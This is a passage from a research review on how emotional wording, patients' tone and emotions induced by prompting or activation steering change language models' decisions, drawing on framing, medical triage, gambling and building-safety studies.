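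Their measure of consistency adds to the problem. If *p* is the share of choices that go to one particular option, the score is

*1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|*.

A chooser gets the full score by switching completely between gains and losses. Here is how four kinds of chooser would score on the pair above:

| Chooser | With gains | With losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average payoff | Gambles | Takes the sure loss | 1 |
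| Follows prospect theory | Takes the sure gain | Gambles | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Takes the sure gain | Takes the sure loss | 0 |
| Chooses at random | Half and half | Half and half | 1 |

The classic framing pattern gets a perfect score on this measure, and so does choosing by coin toss. Ge and colleagues pooled their participants, who as a group were much less decisive than the models, and that difference alone would raise the human score. The score therefore does not establish that conversational models are more prone to framing than people. The finding that reasoning models calculate the average payoff and act on it does not depend on this measure and is much more secure.

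That ability helps only when a calculation can settle the choice. In each of the three pairs, one option has a better average payoff. Payne's options all have the same average payoff, and o3 and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 were no less sensitive to wording than the other models. FrameBench-HPS leaves out the stakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steadiest models in the gambling experiment, changed its recommendation in about a third of comparisons. By contrast, reasoning models showed no drift when a lender's written rule reduced the decision to comparing two numbers. Giving the same models the startup question both as written and with the missing profit added would test this explanation directly.

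### Emotion, emphasis or implied meaning

The gain and loss versions of the startup message differ only by a number and the word "not". The user expresses no feeling in either, so a model that changes its advice is not responding to the user's emotion. The model's own emotion is also a doubtful explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model cannot be averse to losses the way people are, so a framing effect in a model would have to come from patterns in human text. They add that if these patterns are enough to produce the effect in a model, they may also contribute to it in people.

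Language could do this in at least two ways, which Holmes and colleagues illustrate with minced beef. People rate the beef more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". One explanation is that "lean" calls up pleasant associations. The other is that a seller who mentions leanness implies that the meat is leaner than usual, and a sensible listener takes that into account.

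Some evidence from models favours emphasis or association. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that words such as "more" and "less" bias models' answers to simple numerical comparisons, where a speaker's opinion is irrelevant. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, stressing particular values, such as safety or free expression, changed 36% to 47% of decisions in three small models, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. More vivid wording, which is closer to emotional language, changed 9% to 17%, no more than ordinary paraphrases. The comparison is imperfect because some of the value-laden versions arguably changed the facts. For example, one described a post with "harmful ideology" as a contested idea that opens a debate.

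Implied meaning probably also matters. "200 people are saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean at least 200. Payne cites the psychologist David Mandel's finding that the framing effect in the disease problem largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret such numbers. Models may interpret them as people do. When Chandramouli and Gernand let models read the cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the one scenario worded as 400 people dying. The models may also have recognised the famous problem, or reacted to the mention of death.

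The wording in FrameBench-HPS avoids this ambiguity because "will not lead to a positive outcome" is the exact opposite of "will lead to" one. The wording may still suggest the user's attitude, since someone who writes that a plan has an 80% chance of not working sounds inclined to reject it. If models were only inferring this attitude, the instruction to ignore positive and negative phrasing should have stopped them, but the recommendation still changed in 22.8% of pairs. Either the inferred attitude is not the whole explanation or the models followed the instruction poorly. Telling the model that a coin toss had determined the wording would be a better test, because the wording would then reveal nothing about the user.

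## Patients' tone and medical triage advice

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than the case needs, and under-triage is advising less. When Chun and Elkins gave models triage rules with explicit thresholds for vital signs, distressed wording hardly affected the decisions. But people who ask a chatbot about a symptom often give no vital signs, and no rule assigns a level of urgency to "my arms hurt when I sneeze". The model has to judge the danger from the patient's description, and it cannot fully separate the facts from the tone.

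### The same messages for physicians and models

Gourabathina and colleagues gave the same cases to ten physicians and five models. From 1,954 cases they built 6,232 scenarios, each an original case or a rewritten version of one. They collected 7,356 annotations from the physicians and about 226,000 responses from the models. The physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come to a clinic or emergency department, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or a referral. The questions and the rewriting method come from the group's own 2025 study. In the new benchmark, physicians also judged rewritten versions, so each change in the models' advice can be compared with the physicians' judgments.

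Only 590 of the scenarios change the patient's tone. They come from posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where clinicians answer questions, and from a set of cancer cases that each include a message from the patient. GPT-4o rewrote every message in a "colorful" tone, with intensifiers such as "really" and "very", and in an "uncertain" tone, with hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Other rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender.

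An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three physicians on the original version of the case. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, and the physicians scored 90.5%. In the colorful tone, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained for medical use, lost at most 3.6 points under any rewrite. This stability is not a reason to prefer it, because it scored only 74.2% on the original cases, while always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84%.

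These figures suggest that tone matters a great deal to some models, but a comparison with the gender rewrites weakens that conclusion. Gourabathina and colleagues applied the gender rewrites to exam-style cases as well, so their overall figures for gender and tone cover different material. The table uses only the two sources that have tone rewrites. It gives the approximate change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three questions and weighted by the number of cases:

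| | Colorful | Uncertain | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −4.9 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −4.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.2 | −8.5 | −5.3 | −8.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.0 | −6.4 | −7.0 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −15.7 | −14.7 | −12.0 | −11.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.0 | −13.4 | −13.2 | −15.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.5 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 |

GPT-4o's score fell as much when a rewrite removed the patient's gender as when a rewrite made the patient sound unsure. On average, changing the tone lowered GPT-4o's score by about 2.5 points more than changing the gender did, and Qwen's by about 3.6 points more. For Llama and DeepSeek, changing the tone lowered scores no more than changing the gender did. Much of the loss may therefore come from rewriting itself, as in the benchmark experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where paraphrasing lowered accuracy whatever the emotion. Testing a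 rewrite that changed neither tone nor gender would show how much of the loss comes from rewriting alone.

The physicians' scores also fell by a few points under every rewrite, partly because of the scoring method. The correct answer for each case was the majority vote of the physicians who read the original version, so their own votes had helped set the answer they were scored against. Different physicians read the rewritten versions, because nobody saw the same case twice. Ordinary disagreement between doctors would therefore have lowered the scores even if the text had stayed the same.

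### Cases where the physicians' majority held

Gourabathina and colleagues also scored the models on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. They selected these cases separately for each question.

Their summary figures average the tone rewrites with the gender rewrites. The detailed results show the effect of tone alone, again in percentage points and averaged over the three questions:

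| | Colorful | Uncertain | Published average of all four rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | −5.4 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.9 | −5.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −14.8 | −16.2 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.7 | −13.4 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |

With some cases removed, GPT-4o's accuracy loss in the colorful tone fell by about half, from 10.1 points to 5.4. The removed cases were probably a mix of borderline cases and cases whose meaning the rewrite had changed. GPT-4o's largest remaining loss was in judging whether the patient should come in, where the uncertain tone lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%. Qwen's losses hardly shrank. The physicians look steady here partly because of how the cases were selected.

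On whether the patient could manage at home, the physicians' majority changed, and the case was excluded, in 26% of the colorful rewrites and 23% of the gender swaps, even though the gender swaps included exam-style cases on which physicians agree more. On whether the patient should come in, the figures were 12% and 10%. The majority changed about as often with both kinds of rewrite, so most of these changes probably reflect the different physicians who read each version. Three other physicians might well give a patient different advice about staying at home, regardless of the patient's tone.

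Accuracy doesn't show whether the advice became too cautious or too relaxed. Gourabathina and colleagues report that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and that rewriting the messages often made this worse. But they also give examples of errors in both directions. In one, a patient with stomach pain blames a spicy lunch. No model recommended a test or referral for the original message, but all five did when the patient wrote that the lunch was "possibly" spicy and "could be" contributing. In another, a cancer patient reports a week of difficult and painful swallowing. When the message was changed to say "some difficulty" and ask whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models no longer recommended both a visit and a test. The physicians recommended a visit and a test for both versions.

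### How emotional the rewrites were

The rewrites contain little emotion. The prompt for the uncertain tone called for "uncertain/anxious language", but its instructions to GPT-4o were only to add hedges. In its worked example, "Should I be worried?!" became "I'm not sure if I should be worried?", which sounds calmer. The colorful prompt allowed at most two intensifiers per sentence and banned capital letters and the word "URGENT". Its example changed "My arms sometimes hurt" to "My arms really sometimes hurt".

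Neither tone resembles that of the terrified man in the opening example. Both can also carry information, since "really" may describe how strong the pain is and "I think" may mean that the patient is unsure whether they have the symptom. The experiment is therefore better evidence about emphasis and hedging than about fear.

GPT-4o may also have made the Reddit posts clearer when it rewrote them. Two physicians gave the same answer in 86% of comparisons on the original posts, 91% on the colorful rewrites and 93% on the uncertain ones. If they agreed more often because the rewrites were easier to understand, the models were responding to more than a change of tone.

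All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current chatbots use much stronger models. The losses also ranged from almost nothing to 16 points across the five, so these results are a poor basis for predicting how a new model will behave.

The physicians in this comparison also read only short texts with a few changed words, whereas a doctor usually sees and hears the patient. In Birdwell's experiment, the actress's histrionic manner lowered the share of internists who suspected a heart condition by 37 percentage points, far more than any effect of tone in the tables above. Physicians' judgments may be more stable than these models' when a message is slightly reworded, but they could still change when a patient is visibly upset.

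### Patients who exaggerate or play symptoms down

A good adviser would learn how a patient tends to describe symptoms and allow for it. Samanta and colleagues tested whether models do this over several messages. They took 100 cases, split evenly among four urgency levels (emergency, urgent, observation and routine), and divided each into five to eight symptom details. Another language model played the patient and revealed one detail per message in one of four styles. The patient reported accurately, exaggerated, played the symptoms down, or held on to a self-diagnosis that could be wrong.

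Samanta and colleagues tested seven models, all versions of Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. During the conversation, they measured the probability that the model assigned to each level of urgency and each style.

The larger models were good at recognising the style. By the middle of the conversation, the best of them gave the true style a probability of about 80%, where guessing would give 25%. The smallest models stayed close to guessing. However, the models' errors about urgency stayed roughly constant throughout the conversation, even though every message added a symptom.

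Samanta and colleagues then added the model's own best guess about the patient's style to the question about urgency. This reduced the error for several of the medium-sized and large models, which suggests that they had detected the exaggeration or understatement but had not fully used it. The improvement was uneven, and the models best at identifying the style were not always the best at judging urgency. Prompting a model to consider the patient's style might help, but these results don't show that it would work reliably.

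Much of the error had nothing to do with exaggeration, since the models also made many errors with patients who reported accurately. Among these patients, they misjudged between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases, often calling them emergencies. In cases that needed only observation, the smaller models tended to overestimate the urgency and the larger ones to underestimate it.

Most of the models were less accurate in conversation, even with accurate patients. In a passive version of the test, the model received the symptom details in plain form, without a simulated patient. In the active version, it received the same details from a simulated patient and replied after each message. With accurate patients, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower at the end of the active version than in the passive version. The two largest models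 showed no clear difference. The models' own earlier replies may have caused the drop, but the simulated patient had also reworded every detail and may have blurred some of them. Using the reworded messages in the passive version would separate the two explanations.

In a related task, Samanta and colleagues had the models advise people who described a social conflict and judge whether those people were at fault. The person's style made no clear difference to the verdict, but the models argued against justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of replies to people who blamed themselves, compared with at most 5% for other styles. If the same happens in medical conversations, an embarrassed patient could receive much more reassurance than a calm one even when the model rates their cases as equally urgent.

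### When relatives play the symptoms down

Pressure to take a symptom less seriously can also come from someone other than the patient. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that same month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results and one without. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms. This gave 16 conditions for each version of a scenario and 960 responses in total.

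In half of the scenarios, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. In these borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when the message included the relatives' statement and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when it did not. Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The effect remained significant after correction for the eight hypotheses specified in advance. The reported odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It is larger than the fourfold difference in the raw rates mainly because it compares responses within the same case.

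These shifts were rarely errors by the researchers' standard. Only about 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the acceptable range, so almost every shift towards less urgent care ended on the lower of the two acceptable levels. The remark of a relative who has seen the patient may also be some evidence, though weak, that the illness is mild. The choice between the two levels can still matter to the patient, because in 12 of the 15 borderline scenarios they were going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

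In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, the relatives' statement made no significant difference. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses (13.4%) with the statement and 20 of 112 (17.9%) without it, which was the opposite of the expected direction. The statement therefore had a clear effect only where the facts left the right level of care uncertain. Similarly, Chun and Elkins's only large shift came from a rule that left "substantial progress" undefined.

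The test became better known for another result, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Of the 33 errors, 28 were in the asthma scenario. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses to four more typical emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The asthma result is worrying, but it is misleading to say that ChatGPT Health under-triages half of all emergencies.

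Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the prompt didn't reflect how people use health chatbots. It required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even when it would normally ask a question first. After testing five frontier models, they attribute the failures to this format.

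Their objection is weaker against the result about relatives, because the format was the same with and without the remark. The format could still change the size of the effect. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could ask what the relative had noticed or tell the patient not to rely on the relative's opinion, but it could also keep returning to the reassuring remark and give it more weight. The single-message test can't show which is more common.

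### Worry in real patients' messages

*Green Shielding* uses 2,697 requests for a diagnosis that real patients sent to an online medical service. A language model rewrote each request as a neutral case description in the third person. The researchers gave both versions to five models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared the lists of possible diagnoses.

When the descriptions were neutral, the models listed fewer diagnoses, and a larger share of them were plausible. But the lists also included fewer of the most likely conditions and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor would want to rule out. The models behaved as if they needed more evidence before naming a condition. A patient who removed all emotion from a message to get a more objective answer might therefore be less likely to hear about a serious possibility.

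The longer lists cannot be attributed entirely to the patients' worry, because the neutral descriptions also left out their own guesses, irrelevant details and requests for other kinds of help. When the researchers changed only the tone, the lists changed in broadly the same direction, but this step removed both the emotional words and the first person, which nearly all of the original messages (99.6%) used. The models may give longer answers to someone who appears to be the patient.

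Another weakness is that three language models wrote the reference lists. Two physicians checked the lists for 50 messages and agreed that, for 10 of those messages, the list of dangerous conditions was missing at least one diagnosis. The comparison also covers diagnoses but not urgency. A model could name a dangerous condition and still tell the patient to wait.

The same researchers' test with exam questions isolates the effect of worry better. Adding a sentence of urgency and anxiety lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on one benchmark by only 1.2 percentage points, from 59.9% to 58.7%. But 13.6% of the answers changed between right and wrong, which implies that about 7.4% went from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right. Unless most of these changes were random variation, the worried sentence changed many individual diagnoses without making the model much less accurate on average.

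### Tone compared with models' usual caution

A patient's tone matters less if the model gives nearly everyone the same advice. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 Thinking, on 45 cases that real patients had described online. For the 13 patients who needed only self-care, the models with a plain prompt recommended self-care in 13.4% of their answers and professional care in the rest.

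ChatGPT Health showed a similar tendency. When the right advice was to monitor the problem at home, it recommended more urgent care in 64.8% of its responses, and in 95.3% when measurements such as vital signs were missing.

Two other studies tested newer models. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave 50 written cases to six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. Where a study compared several models separately, the table gives the range:

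| Test | Advice too urgent | Advice not urgent enough | Home-care cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and Feufel, ten ChatGPT models | – | – | 13% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health, clear cases | 25% | 9% | 35% |
| Breathing problems, three models | 5–7% | 5–13% | – |
| Cai and colleagues, six models | 3–11% | 3–9% | 52–88% |

The newer models did better, but their test cases may also have been easier. Half of the urological cases needed an emergency department, a need that models usually recognise, and the researchers had written the cases to include the relevant details. Kopka and Feufel instead used patients' own descriptions, correcting only the typing errors. The newer models may still over-triage when descriptions are that vague.

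For mild complaints, the usual caution of the older models is a much larger problem than tone. In the re-analysis by Gourabathina and colleagues, tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Including measurements raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy on home-care cases from 4.7% to 65.6%. Telling the ChatGPT models to compare each case with typical ones and to think through what would happen if the patient followed the advice raised their accuracy on self-care cases from 13.4% to 29.8%. A patient with a mild complaint may therefore gain more by adding a temperature or pulse than by writing calmly.

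This caution can also hide an effect of tone. If a model already sends 95% of patients with mild complaints to a doctor, fearful wording can raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points, so the model would look stable in a test on such cases even if it reacted strongly to fear. Downplaying symptoms could change the advice much more, and whether that makes the advice more accurate depends on the case. It could correct unnecessary caution about a harmless bruise, but it could also delay treatment for a heart attack.

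Random variation is another useful comparison. Cai and colleagues submitted every case three times in separate conversations. All three answers agreed on the level of urgency in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, which implies that two answers to the same case would differ roughly 3% to 15% of the time. Some cases included downplayed symptoms or a relative's mistaken explanation, but the published results do not report these cases separately, so it is unclear how well these newer models resist such cues.

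Several of the most serious errors arose from reassuring facts in prompts that had no emotional wording. In Cai and colleagues' study, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had a slight fever, with numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs emergency surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and recommended a routine appointment that day or the next. It advised emergency care only if the fever rose, the swelling spread or substantial pain developed. ChatGPT Health made a similar error in the asthma scenario, repeatedly citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason not to recommend the emergency department.

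## Inducing an emotion in the model by prompt or by activation steering

In most of the experiments so far, the emotion or slant was in the user's words. Researchers have also tried to induce the emotion in the model itself, with much larger effects. A model told to be afraid can stop gambling almost entirely, and steering a model with a fear vector can nearly triple the number of unsafe buildings it detects. Whether these results apply when the user is frightened depends on what each method does to the model.

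### How priming and steering work

Emotion priming changes only the text, but a passage at the start of a prompt can influence every word the model writes after it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told models to pretend to be a person feeling a particular emotion. For fear, they added details such as not feeling safe and expecting the worst. They varied the intensity with words such as "highly". In a less direct method, the model writes a scene that would arouse the emotion without naming it, and the scene stays in the conversation during the task.

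Activation steering changes the model's calculations and leaves the prompt alone. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activation. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model many emotional and many neutral texts or images, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract the neutral average from the emotional one. The difference is the emotion vector.
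3. Give the model an unrelated task, and add a multiple of the vector to its activations at that layer as it works.

If *h* is the activation, *v* the vector and *k* the chosen strength, the model continues with

*h′ = h + kv*.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 2) for frightening texts and (1, 2) for neutral ones. The fear vector would be the difference, (4, 0). Adding half of it to an activation of (2, 6) gives (4, 6), which moves the first number towards its average for frightening texts and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect.

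The steering strength has to be small. Zhou used half of the measured difference between frightening and neutral pictures, or about 7% of the typical size of an activation, at each of three layers. At twice that strength, the model's accuracy at naming the emotion in a picture fell from 61% to 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A vector also captures every other systematic difference between the two groups of examples, such as more mentions of weapons and hospitals, which may occur in frightening texts. Researchers therefore compare the effect of an emotion vector with that of a random vector of the same size, which shows how much of the effect could come from any disturbance of that size.

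### Fear and the choice to gamble

Tak and colleagues had models choose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either a prize or nothing. The sure amount was $10, $20, $50 or $100, and the chance of winning was between 30% and 70%. They set the prize so that the gamble's average payoff was within 15% of the sure amount. A typical choice would be $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55. The gamble pays $22 on average, so a model that maximises its average payoff should take it.

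They described the choices with a formula in the style of prospect theory. For a prize *G* with probability *p* and a sure amount *S*, the difference in subjective value is

*ΔU = w(p)u(G) − u(S)*,

where *u(x) = x^ρ* and *w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]*. The probability of gambling is

*P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(τΔU + b)])*.

The parameter *ρ* sets how quickly the value of extra money declines. At *ρ* = 1, $55 is worth 2.75 times as much as $20, but at *ρ* = 0.8 the ratio falls to about 2.2 and the sure $20 becomes the better choice. The parameters *α* and *β* set the weight given to a stated probability. A 40% chance counts as 40% when both are 1, but as 16% when *β* is raised to 2. A high *τ* makes the choice respond sharply to value, and *b* is a general leaning towards or away from gambling.

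Tak and colleagues estimated these parameters in separate steps. To draw the basic risk curve, they assumed undistorted values and probabilities and fitted only *τ* and *b*. They then fitted the probability weights and the curvature of *u*. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model:

| | No emotion | Fear priming | Fear steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Switches sharply to the gamble once it is worth more | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but still responds to the payoff |
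| Weight given to probabilities | Close to the stated probability | Very low, even for high probabilities | Too low for small and moderate probabilities |
| Curvature *ρ* | About 1 | Below 1 | Below 1, falling gradually as strength increases |

Without an induced emotion, the model's choices followed the average payoff almost exactly. Anger priming had the opposite effect to fear priming and made the model gamble even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. Milder wording only slightly weakened the effect of priming.

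The near-total refusal to gamble is less extreme than it sounds, because no gamble was worth more than 15% above the sure amount. By the formula, a perfectly consistent chooser with *ρ* = 0.7 would also refuse all of them. In a second set of gambles, with equal chances of a gain and a loss, the model primed with fear rejected every one, which is stronger evidence of an extreme reaction.

The fitted curves also cannot show why a model always refuses to gamble. It might undervalue large prizes, distrust the stated probabilities or follow a rule against gambling, and its choices would be the same in each case. With the larger Qwen3-8B, refusals were so common under fear priming that Tak and colleagues could not fit a stable curve.

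Steering gave more gradual shifts than priming, but they were smaller and less reliable across the study's tasks. It matched human behaviour better in a test of sadness, in which the model chose between an urn with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. Sad people tend to avoid the unknown urn less than other people do. Steering towards sadness moved Qwen3-4B in that direction, while priming moved it slightly the other way. In Olmo3-7B, however, priming separated the emotions more cleanly than steering did when Tak and colleagues fitted *ρ*. The finding that steering is more human-like therefore depends on the model.

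### A model told to be afraid

The reasoning that the Qwen3 models wrote before answering suggests why fear priming has such a strong effect. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It first wrote that the user wanted it to "pretend to be a human experiencing fear", then worked out what such a person might prefer, and chose the $100.

A moral dilemma gives clearer evidence that the model was playing a role. Option A saves one life for certain. Option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Even the worst outcome of B is better than A, so caution cannot justify choosing A. Qwen3-4B, primed with fear, correctly calculated that B saves 3.5 lives on average and wrote that B was probably the correct answer. It then chose A because its instructions were to pretend to be afraid. In another example, Qwen3-8B, primed with anger,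 wrote that it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because its anger made it stop caring.

These published examples support Tak and colleagues' interpretation that a primed model reasons about how an emotion ought to affect a choice, although the examples are few and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what determined its answer. If that interpretation is right, fear priming measures the model's beliefs about how frightened people choose. The film-clip experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that those beliefs may be wrong.

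A model that plays a frightened gambler and refuses to gamble has followed its instructions. The refusal would be a mistake, though, if the developer wanted the fear to affect only the character's tone. Researchers could test whether the model can make this separation by telling it that the emotion should affect its tone but not its decisions.

Steering gives the model no such instruction, and a steered model's reasoning reads differently. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B strongly towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking, lost track of the question and began asking which option was worse. Some of the effect of strong steering may therefore be confusion.

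Earlier research on anxiety used the less direct form of priming, in which the model imagines a scene. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these studies. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) found that induced anxiety increased exploration and bias in tasks such as the two-armed bandit, where a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to standard emotion questionnaires changed with the induced state. These changes may mean only that the model recognised the mood of the preceding text.

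Ho and colleagues tested whether an imagined scene affects a longer series of choices. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per draw but have large penalties that lead to an overall loss, while the other two pay $50 and make a profit overall. Four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters played the game, either after writing a happy, sad, angry or anxious scene or without writing one. The models learned to prefer the profitable decks, and on average the induced emotion did not significantly affect their performance.

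The effects of anger depended on the model and on the program that ran it. In the simplest program, an angry scene made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. Neither change reliably led to better or worse choices afterwards.

This is weak evidence that emotion has no effect. With 18 runs per condition, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The scene also appeared only once, before the game, so its influence may have faded as wins and losses accumulated. The result does fit the idea that much of priming's effect comes from the instruction to act afraid, since these models received no such instruction. Comparing the same model's lottery choices after an instruction to act afraid and after an imagined scene would test this directly.

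### A fear vector and unsafe buildings

Zhou used steering to correct a model that too often failed to identify unsafe buildings. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first described photographs of a building after an earthquake. It then used its description, similar past cases and inspection rules to rate the building as safe, restricted or unsafe. Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model identified only 10 of these (27.0%), but it rated none of the other 28 buildings unsafe.

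Zhou built the fear vector from photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, after removing those that appeared to show damaged buildings, war, fire or flooding. Removing them reduced the risk that the vector would represent only rubble. Adding the vector raised the number of unsafe buildings detected to 28 (75.7%).

The number of false alarms follows from the published totals. The steered model called 38 buildings unsafe and was right about 28, so the other 10 were false alarms. The same subtraction gives the other rows of the table:

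| Condition | Detected, of 37 unsafe | False alarms, of 28 others | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The published values of *d′* and *c* confirm these counts. With Zhou's correction for small samples, the hit rate under fear is 28.5/38, or 75.0%, and the false-alarm rate is 10.5/29, or 36.2%. Their *z* values are 0.67 and −0.35, which give *d′* = 1.03 and *c* = −0.16, as published.

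The criterion fell by 1.5, so the model called buildings unsafe on far weaker evidence, but discrimination did not improve. The random vector and a vector for happiness had no significant effect on detection (*p* = 0.46 and 0.84), which suggests that the effect depended on the fear vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations.

It is less certain whether the fear vector made discrimination worse. The unsteered *d′* depends heavily on the correction for zero false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate had been 5%, there would still have been a 24% chance of seeing none among 28 buildings, and the true *d′* would have been about 1.03, the same as under fear. The steered *d′* also has a standard error of about 0.33. The experiment shows a large change in readiness to warn and no sign of better judgment, but it is too small to rule out a modest change in discrimination in either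 direction.

The lower threshold helped in this test because most of the buildings were unsafe. The share that the model correctly classified as unsafe or not rose from 58% to 71%. Suppose instead that only 50 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe. At the same rates, the steered model would find about 38 of them instead of 14, but it would also wrongly classify about 340 others as unsafe. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from missing a dangerous building compared with inspecting or closing a sound one.

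A simpler way to get more warnings is to lower the threshold on the model's own probabilities. When Zhou lowered it until the unsteered model also called 38 buildings unsafe, *d′* was only 0.53. The published figures imply that the unsteered model detected 25 unsafe buildings and raised 13 false alarms, compared with 28 and 10 under steering. Zhou presents this result as a practical reason to prefer steering, but a difference of three buildings in each count is too small to establish that steering is better.

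The change in *c* describes the model's final ratings but does not identify an internal threshold. When Zhou steered the model only while it described the photographs, the model detected 17 more unsafe buildings. When Zhou left the descriptions unchanged and steered only the final decision, the model detected one more. The vector thus acted mainly by changing the descriptions. Adding and subtracting the vector both raised the average severity in the descriptions but moved the final ratings in opposite directions, so the vector did not simply make the damage sound worse.

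The vector also may not represent fear. Frightening photographs show threatening situations, so the vector may represent danger in the picture rather than an emotional state. Adding it would then naturally make a building look less safe. Or the vector may represent unpleasantness in general. Zhou had planned to compare fear with sadness, but the sadness vector made the model label almost all pictures as sad at every positive strength tested.

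### Reasoning and random vectors

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning makes a model's choices more consistent but also more sensitive to an induced emotion.

The researchers measured consistency by testing four requirements from the theory of rational choice. A chooser should give the same answer when the options appear in the opposite order. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. When a gamble pays either $30 or $10 and the chance of $30 rises, the chooser should switch from a sure $20 to the gamble only once. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options should not reverse a preference. Reasoning models met these requirements more often than models that answered immediately. Inducing emotion modestly lowered Qwen3-4B's scores, and stronger induction lowered them more.

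Models that answered immediately often gambled at nearly the same rate whatever the gamble was worth. When they reasoned first, their choices followed the payoff, but an instruction to feel afraid also influenced them more. Reasoning plausibly lets a model use its instructions as well as the odds. The model can calculate that the gamble is worth $22 and then cite its supposed fear as a reason to take the $20.

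Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern with steering. They tested 23 models of up to about 4 billion parameters in seven types of game involving cooperation, trust, bargaining or bidding. They added vectors for six emotions and measured how far each decision moved, as a share of the possible range. In 18 of the 23 models, decisions moved further when the model reasoned first.

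The direction of the shifts varied by model and game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Several models in the second role changed their decisions in the direction that research on people predicts. In an escalation game, where players keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already spent, the shifts were close to zero on average or opposite to the predicted direction. Gemma models changed their decisions about as much as many other models did, but in no consistent direction.

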